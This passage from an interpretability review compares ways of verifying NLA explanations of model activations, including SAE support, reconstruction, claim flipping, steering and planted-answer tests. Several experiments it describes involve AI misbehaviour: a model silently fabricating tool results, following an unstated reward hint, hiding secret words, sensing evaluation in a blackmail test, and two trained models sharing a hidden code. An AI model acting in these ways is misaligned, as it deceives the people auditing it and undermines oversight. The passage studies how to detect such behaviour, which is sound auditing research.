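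The explainer may have failed because the facts were hard to find in the activations, not because it ignored readable information. In a related experiment with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a simple classifier trained on the activations was right only 18 to 38 percent of the time. Stronger evidence comes from the reverse test, in which Li and colleagues taught the facts to the explainer but not to the model under study. The LatentQA explainer still gave the "right" answer 12 to 45 percent of the time. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses from a short list, but they must have come from the explainer, because the model under study had never learned the facts. SAE features might not reveal that the explainer supplied an answer, because a feature for food preferences would support a claim about someone's favorite dish whichever dish the explainer named.

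A text-only baseline would show how much SAE support depends on reading the activation. A language model gets the text up to the same token and writes an explanation $e_{\text{text}}$ in the NLA's format, with about as many claims. The same judge compares both explanations with the same features $F_t$:

$$\text{gain} = \text{support}(e_{\text{NLA}}, F_t) - \text{support}(e_{\text{text}}, F_t)$$

If the gain is near zero, the agreement is no better than a reader of the text could have achieved. It is then no evidence that the NLA found anything hidden, though the NLA's claims may still be true. The gain could be negative, since a reader of the text has less need to invent details than the NLA does. If the gain is clearly positive, the NLA has probably extracted something that the reader missed, provided the judge isn't just favouring the NLA's wording.

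This baseline removes agreement that remains after the control with features from the wrong token. In the ferry example, only the prediction that the next word would name bad weather survived that control. But anyone who reads that a ferry stayed in port "because of high" can make the same prediction, so a text-only explanation would probably include it too.

The result depends on which model does the reading. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the era of a book or the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of their 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of a few of its own activations than when it read the document. The NLA therefore seems to reveal knowledge that Qwen can't report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the document alone, so an auditor using Opus would learn more about the author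 by skipping the NLA. However, Opus's answers from the document don't show what Qwen had worked out about the author, which may be what the auditor wants to know.

Sometimes the input text can't explain a verbalizer's answer. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used three copies of a model, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word without saying it. The researchers gave all three the same text and applied the same verbalizer, trained on the original model, to their activations. It gave three different answers. Since the text was the same, the difference must come from the activations. This is good evidence for the explanations' claims about the secret words, but their other claims could still be invented.

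### Truth about the text and truth about the model

Denamganaï distinguishes truths about the input, the activation, and the model's whole computation, including what the model plans or intends. A transcript can settle only claims about the input. The error rates above therefore don't apply directly to the claims that matter most in an audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their analysis covers only claims about the text, and Lek and colleagues exclude claims about hidden computation and predictions of future text.

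A claim can be false about the text but contain something true about the activation. The Korean passage may not mention the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, but the activation of a model processing text about Korean records could well represent that title. The explanation would then be wrong only in saying that the title appears in the passage. A claim can also be correct about the text without being based on the activation, as when the verbalizer correctly guesses that a storm kept the ferry in port.

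SAE features can provide evidence that the passage cannot, because the encoder computes them from the activation. If a feature specific to the Sillok is active although the passage never mentions the work, that is evidence that the model represents it. But Bayes' rule still requires the rate at which false claims match, and nobody has ground truth for claims about the activation from which to measure that rate. A researcher can use the rate for claims about the text instead, but has to assume that false claims of both kinds match equally often.

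Training an NLA to be more accurate about the text may not make it more accurate about the model's computation. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones in the last 50 training steps of their improved NLA. These claims became substantially more accurate, but the improved NLA did no better than the standard one at showing whether a misleading hint had changed the model's answer.

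For that test, they gave Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions with a black square next to each correct answer, then one with the square next to a wrong answer. If Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square and checked whether the answer changed. A judge then tried to tell from the NLA explanation whether the square had influenced Qwen. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. They cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which NLAs and several other methods that use activations were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behavior.

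A list of SAE features would have similar trouble with the hint. Suppose a feature labeled "marked correct answers" is active at the last square. This would match the claim that Qwen followed the hint, but the same square is present when Qwen makes the mistake for some other reason, so the feature may be just as active then. If true and false claims match equally often, then by Bayes' rule a match doesn't change the probability that Qwen followed the hint.

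## Checks that do not need an SAE

SAE support often can't distinguish a true detail from a false one on the same topic, so an auditor who cares about details needs other checks. Several require no dictionary or feature labels. The auditor can rebuild the activation from the explanation, steer the model with the explanation, compare it with a planted answer, or use it to predict what the model will do.

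### Deleting claims from an explanation

An NLA's reconstructor tests an explanation as a whole, but its FVE doesn't rate single claims. To test one claim, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted it, ran the reconstructor on the remaining text and measured how much the error grew. They then compared this increase with a judge's verdict on whether the claim was true of the source text.

Deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the text increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak verifier of individual claims. It is best at detecting false claims unrelated to the text, which a feature list would probably also detect.

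Šekrst and Geld argue from the second trend that a claim helps when its wording moves the reconstruction towards the activation, and that true claims help more because they are usually closest to the text. If the reconstructor responded to truth instead, a false claim would not help, however close it came to the subject. They add that a reward for truth should have reduced the rate of false claims during training, but the rate stayed flat. This second argument is weaker, because a slight preference for true claims might be too small to change the rate.

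The deletion test also undervalues any claim that an explanation repeats. If every snippet mentions a rabbit, deleting one mention leaves the reconstructor with the others, so the error hardly changes even if the claim is true. SAE support avoids this problem because the judge compares each claim with the features separately.

### Flipping a claim to a false alternative

Deletion shortens an explanation as well as changing its content. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, instead replaced one claim at a time with a false alternative and kept the rest. The test uses a reconstruction score that is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match:

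$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\cos(\hat{h}, h) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

$h$ is the activation, $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction, and the floor is the average cosine similarity between mismatched reconstructions and activations. A claim counts as grounded if flipping it lowers the score by more than a chosen threshold.

Suppose the floor is 0.5 and the explanation of the ferry text gives a cosine of 0.90, for a score of 0.80. Changing "ferry" to "train" lowers the cosine to 0.84 and the score to 0.68. Changing "400 passengers" to "300 passengers" lowers the cosine only to 0.895 and the score to 0.79. With a threshold of 0.05, the claim about the ferry is grounded and the number of passengers is not. A feature labeled "ships and boats" could not distinguish 400 passengers from 300, and a lenient judge might accept either number.

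Dingeto tested 1,517 specific claims made by the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The NLA's explanations had a reconstruction score of 0.84, but only 2.1 percent of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05 (4.2 percent at 0.02 and 1.6 percent at 0.10). The score stayed high after paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words. The NLA therefore seems to rebuild activations mainly from the gist of its explanations.

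The 2 percent is a lower bound because the test can miss claims that are grounded in the activation. In a related control, Dingeto added candidate topics to explanations and ranked them by reconstruction. When the activation was known to encode a topic, this method found it only 28 percent of the time. If flips also detected only 28 percent of grounded claims, the true share of grounded claims would be about $2.1/0.28 = 7.5$ percent, which is still small.

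Evidence that doesn't depend on the reconstructor supports the same conclusion. Dingeto trained probes, simple linear classifiers that each extract one kind of fact from an activation. After correction for chance, the probes recovered the gist about 18 percent of the time and specific facts about 6 percent. Many details may be absent from the activation, in which case any verbalizer statement of them would be a guess.

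A grounded claim can still be false, because wrong names can also improve the reconstruction. The flip test can therefore detect details that don't affect the reconstruction, but it misses false details that improve it.

### Why one false claim costs so little

Denamganaï found the same weakness by comparing whole explanations. The reconstructor could pick out the right activation from 40 candidates for 95.0 percent of the explanations, and for 94.9 percent when one claim was falsified. But the true version matched the activation better than the falsified one in only 60.2 percent of comparisons, as reported earlier. Falsifying two or four claims made no clear difference.

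In one conversation about trademark compliance, the falsified explanation had "copyright" in place of "trademark" and was otherwise identical. Geometry explains why such a change costs so little. The reconstructor's estimate normally misses the activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one word moves the estimate by about 1.6 degrees, nearly at right angles to the existing error. Treating the angles as sides of a right triangle gives the new error approximately:

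$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06$$

Denamganaï found that explanations with one false claim increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees on average. An explanation of a different conversation increased it by almost 24 degrees. Lightly rewording an explanation while keeping every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much as adding a falsehood. An auditor who ranked explanations by reconstruction error would therefore tend to prefer the original wording with a false claim added to a paraphrase that is entirely true.

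The comparison favoured the NLA because the reconstructor had trained with the verbalizer and its output could be scored against the real activation. A human auditor has neither advantage. But the result comes from one released NLA, and all the altered claims were about the conversation, not the model's plans or beliefs.

Reconstruction training can also leave a whole explanation false. In the earlier experiment with deliberately false warm-start descriptions, the NLA began reinforcement learning with an FVE of 0.33, versus 0.61 for an ordinary NLA. Training closed nearly all of this gap, but the share of plausible claims rose only from 0.08 percent to 0.7 percent.

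The same researchers found that reconstruction does remove one kind of bad content. They had Claude end every warm-start description with the same sentence about destroying Carthage. Reinforcement learning eliminated it within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that is identical for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor. Reconstruction therefore discourages generic claims, whereas an SAE check can count them as supported if they match a common feature.

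### False wording that works as a code

An explanation may also help the reconstructor through a code that only the two trained models share. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their snippets and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training, so the NLAs probably weren't encoding much hidden information in exact wording or order.

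Dingeto found a code that such a test could miss. In an artificial setting, texts came from templates with a few slots, so the correct content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer filled some slots with false values that the reconstructor had come to rely on. In a made-up example, whenever a customer is angry, a verbalizer might write that the stall sells fish. A paraphrase or a French translation would still mention fish, so the reconstructor could still tell that the customer is angry.

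Replacing the reconstructor with one trained separately exposed the code. The share of grounded claims in the affected slots fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent, while true claims stayed grounded. An SAE could expose the same problem because it is also trained separately from the verbalizer. No fish feature should be active on a text about an angry customer at a vegetable stall, so a claim about fish would have no matching feature. Nobody has shown that NLAs for large models use such codes.

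Dingeto proposes retraining the model under study so that chosen facts stay easy to read from its activations. A separate probe can then check the verbalizer's claims about those facts. On Pythia-160M, a small open model, the probe ranked true claims above false ones 96 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent without the retraining. When an adversary edited the explanations to make false claims while keeping the reconstruction score high, the figure was 95 percent with retraining. Without it, the figure fell to 51 percent, about the same as guessing. The method covers only facts chosen in advance, and it can't check a model without retraining it.

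### Finding a state without explaining it

These tests do not resolve the objection that a text can identify an activation and still misdescribe it. Šekrst and Geld imagine an explanation in which the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The listed words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. Someone could then replace the claim about softening bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only as much as the new wording changed the reconstruction.

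Neither the deletion experiment nor SAE support answers this objection. The experiment covered only claims about the source text. A feature labeled "apologies and bad news" fits the first half of the explanation, but the label only describes when the feature fires, so it isn't evidence of a decision to soften anything.

Šekrst and Geld prefer tests that change the model's internal state and measure the effect on its output. Their example is an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the original features had not represented the US state, replacing them would probably not have changed the answer in this way.

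### Steering with an edited explanation

An NLA allows a similar test without any features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edit an explanation, run the original and the edited version through the reconstructor, and subtract one result from the other. The difference $\Delta$ is a steering vector, which they add to the activation $h$ while the model runs:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

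The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. At 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation, which is a substantial change.

The researchers applied this to the carrot couplet, where, according to the NLA, Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, and steered only at the line break. At strengths of 0.5 and above, no couplet ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers put the success rate at roughly half because some couplets were garbled, such as one that compared the man's hunger to "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

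Replacing the activation entirely with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA read the layer where earlier research had located the planning. An intervention can therefore fail because the NLA reads the wrong layer rather than because the explanation is wrong.

Steering can test whether the supposed plan affects the next line, which a list of SAE features can't show. However, the steering vector might make the model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had planned to write "rabbit". A researcher could control for this by adding the same vector at a token where the explanation mentions no rhyme. If "mouse" appeared just as often, the steering result would be poor evidence for the supposed plan.

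The researchers' second experiment avoids this problem because the edit doesn't mention the desired answer. A line of code in the system prompt indicated that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the line, it always gave an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five explanations of a token at the end of that line, averaged the resulting vectors, and added the average at the same token. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did, and every answer was still a number.

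Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captured a belief that influenced the choice of number. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, that adding the vector may work like telling the model in a prompt that even numbers are penalized. A model would respond to that whether the original state was a belief, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards some output. The effect is also fragile, since small changes to the prompt alter how often Opus gives even numbers, and the researchers note that the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

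### Changing the situation instead of the explanation

Researchers can also change the model's situation and check whether the explanations of its activations change as expected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for claims that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They read explanations at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the transcript if any contained such a claim.

More than 5 percent of transcripts were flagged on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model's output never expressed a suspicion of being tested. The researchers then steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested, using vectors that did not come from the NLA. On all six evaluations, the flagged share rose with steering in one direction and fell with steering in the other. When the researchers made the prompts more realistic, the share fell or stayed the same on all eleven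 evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise.

This check would detect an NLA whose explanations mention testing regardless of the situation. It could also be applied to feature lists, which would compare the two methods more fairly than counting how often they agree. But Šekrst and Geld object that an activation might encode only that a prompt is artificial or looks like a benchmark. The explanations would then change as expected even if the model believed nothing about being tested.

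The flagged share also doesn't measure the strength of a belief. On an evaluation that tests whether the model will resort to blackmail, the NLA detected less suspicion than the model openly expressed, apparently because the sample of 50 random tokens often missed the short passage where the model expressed it.

### Tests with planted answers

Researchers can check explanations against information they put into the model themselves. In one of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, they add a direction for one of 58 concepts to Qwen3-8B's activations at layer 12, then check whether the NLA explanation mentions the concept. The added concept is close to a known correct answer for the activation itself, which the source text can't provide. Researchers could use the same injections to calibrate SAE support by checking how often a matching feature fires.

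The standard NLA, trained on layer 24, reported an injected concept more reliably when it read layer 12 or 18. It also did better with activations from an early layer on six fine-tuned versions of Qwen that were hiding a secret word, such as "snow" or "moon". An NLA that reads 28 layers at once was better at both tasks. An SAE that reads only layer 24 might miss the same information as the standard NLA, so the two could agree perfectly at that layer while both miss the secret word.

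The injection test also shows a drawback of checking explanations against the source text. When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded claims that were true of the text and penalized false ones, the NLA became less sensitive to injected concepts. This is probably because an injected concept isn't in the text, so a judge who reads only the text would treat a correct report of it as made up. An auditor looking for hidden thoughts has the same problem, since those thoughts may not be in the text either.

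Their test for silent fabrication is closer to a real audit. Qwen is asked to look up a fact, a citation or a status with a broken tool, and the researchers keep the cases where it makes up a result without disclosing this. A judge then looks for signs in the explanation that Qwen represents the result as false. One explanation included the phrase "mock license records". The correct answer is less certain in this test, because the researchers know that the result is made up but not that Qwen's activations represent this. The scores also varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use the test to compare NLAs.

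The results also depend on which token positions the NLA explains. Averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens before explaining them made fabrications easier to find, until the window extended beyond the made-up passage. For secret words, widening the window always worsened the results, because the word was mostly readable at the start of the assistant's turn. The NLA may therefore miss an answer because of which positions were sampled.

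Success on one planted answer also does not reliably predict success on another. Every score rose during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, scores for secret words and injected concepts kept rising for most of training, while scores for the misleading hint and a blog author's age hardly changed.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* introduced AObench, a set of eleven such tasks for activation oracles. They include finding a secret word, naming the numbers in a calculation, detecting flattery, and predicting whether a model is about to abandon its line of reasoning. Other tasks penalize invented details and answers too vague to be wrong. New training data, more layers and stronger injection of the activations raised the overall score from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

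One of the tasks tests whether an oracle only recovers the text. It supplies activations from identical tokens that followed different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ meaningfully. An SAE comparison could use the same design. If an explanation matched the features from the other context just as well, the match would depend on the tokens and not on what the model had computed from the context.

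Accuracy can understate how well an oracle distinguishes cases. On a test for flattery, an older oracle was right 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing, because it tended to answer "no" to everything. Yet ranking the cases by its relative preference for "yes" put a positive case above a negative one 83 percent of the time. The number of activations mattered more on the task about abandoned reasoning, where the same oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The higher score was better than Qwen3-8B's when it was asked the same question with the full text. Language models judge the open-ended answers, so noisy judges are a problem for AObench as well as for SAE support.

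### Predicting what the model would do

Planted facts may be easier to find than causes that arise naturally. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested an NLA, an SAE and an activation oracle on behaviour that nobody had planted. They sampled 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had Claude pick out unexpected behaviour. An agent then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour recurred.

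In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of values returned by `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 responses, so the misleading names were probably the cause.

Each experiment became a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. A claim counted as true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it moved by at most 15. A predictor agent, Claude Opus 4.8, received the original transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could also make up to five calls to one of the tools:

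| Tool | What the agent received | Gain over the transcript alone |
|---|---|---|
| NLA | Explanations of up to 32 activations per call | None |
| SAE | Labels of the top 15 features on up to 32 tokens per call | None |
| Activation oracle | An answer to a question about part of the transcript | None |

The result was the same for Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B, and with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor. Other settings and prompts did not help, even when Claude Fable 5 optimized them overnight for each tool.

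The agent did use the tools, which sometimes revealed something useful, such as a memorized association. But at other times they misled the agent or missed the relevant information, and this offset the gains. Their output almost always mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever how the two were related. NLA explanations stated a causal link for only 0.6 percent of the claims whose edit changed the behaviour.

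This seriously limits what SAE support can establish. In the Gemma example, an explanation might mention parameter names and a numerical range, and the active features might fully support both. The auditor still wouldn't know whether renaming the parameters would fix the mistake.

The study doesn't show that either method is better. It also doesn't show that their descriptions are false, because a description can be true and still add no information beyond the transcript. Some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so nobody knows how much better the predictions could have been. The agent also could not steer the model, because that would have been too close to running the experiment.

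This result seems to conflict with the reward-model audit, in which an NLA helped. Karvonen and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model to have a hidden quirk often leaves content in its activations that is unrelated to the prompt, so an auditor can look for content that seems out of place. But the cause of natural behaviour is usually something already in the prompt, such as a parameter name, so it doesn't stand out.

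Defenders of NLAs recommend them mainly for suggesting hypotheses, which this test doesn't measure. Karvonen and colleagues therefore looked at four case studies from the NLA paper, including the couplet and the replies in Russian. They report that Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. An explanation could still help an auditor choose which of several plausible guesses to investigate first.

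### The checks compared

The costs below assume that the auditor already has the explanations.

| Check | What it takes as true | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE support | The features and their labels are accurate | An SAE for the same layer, labels and a judge | False details on the right topic; true claims about concepts missing from the dictionary |
| Source text | The text settles the claim | A judge | Claims about the model's internal state |
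| Reconstruction of the whole explanation | A text that rebuilds the activation describes it | One run of the reconstructor | Single false claims; codes shared by the two models |
| Deleting or flipping a claim | A claim that affects reconstruction has a basis in the activation | An edit and another reconstructor run for each claim | False wording that helps; true claims that barely matter |
| Steering with an edited explanation | The reconstructor turns the edit into the right direction | Access to the model's activations and many sampled outputs | A vector can work even if the original claim was false |
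| Changing the situation | The change affects the belief in question and little else | Matched prompts or steering vectors, with explanations for each condition | Other states that change along with the belief |
| Planted answers | The activation contains what the researcher planted | New tasks or fine-tuned models, often for each model under study | Facts that arise naturally may be harder to find |
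| Predicting behaviour | A good explanation helps predict the effect of an edit | About $1–2 per investigated behaviour, plus the predictor | True claims that don't help with the prediction |
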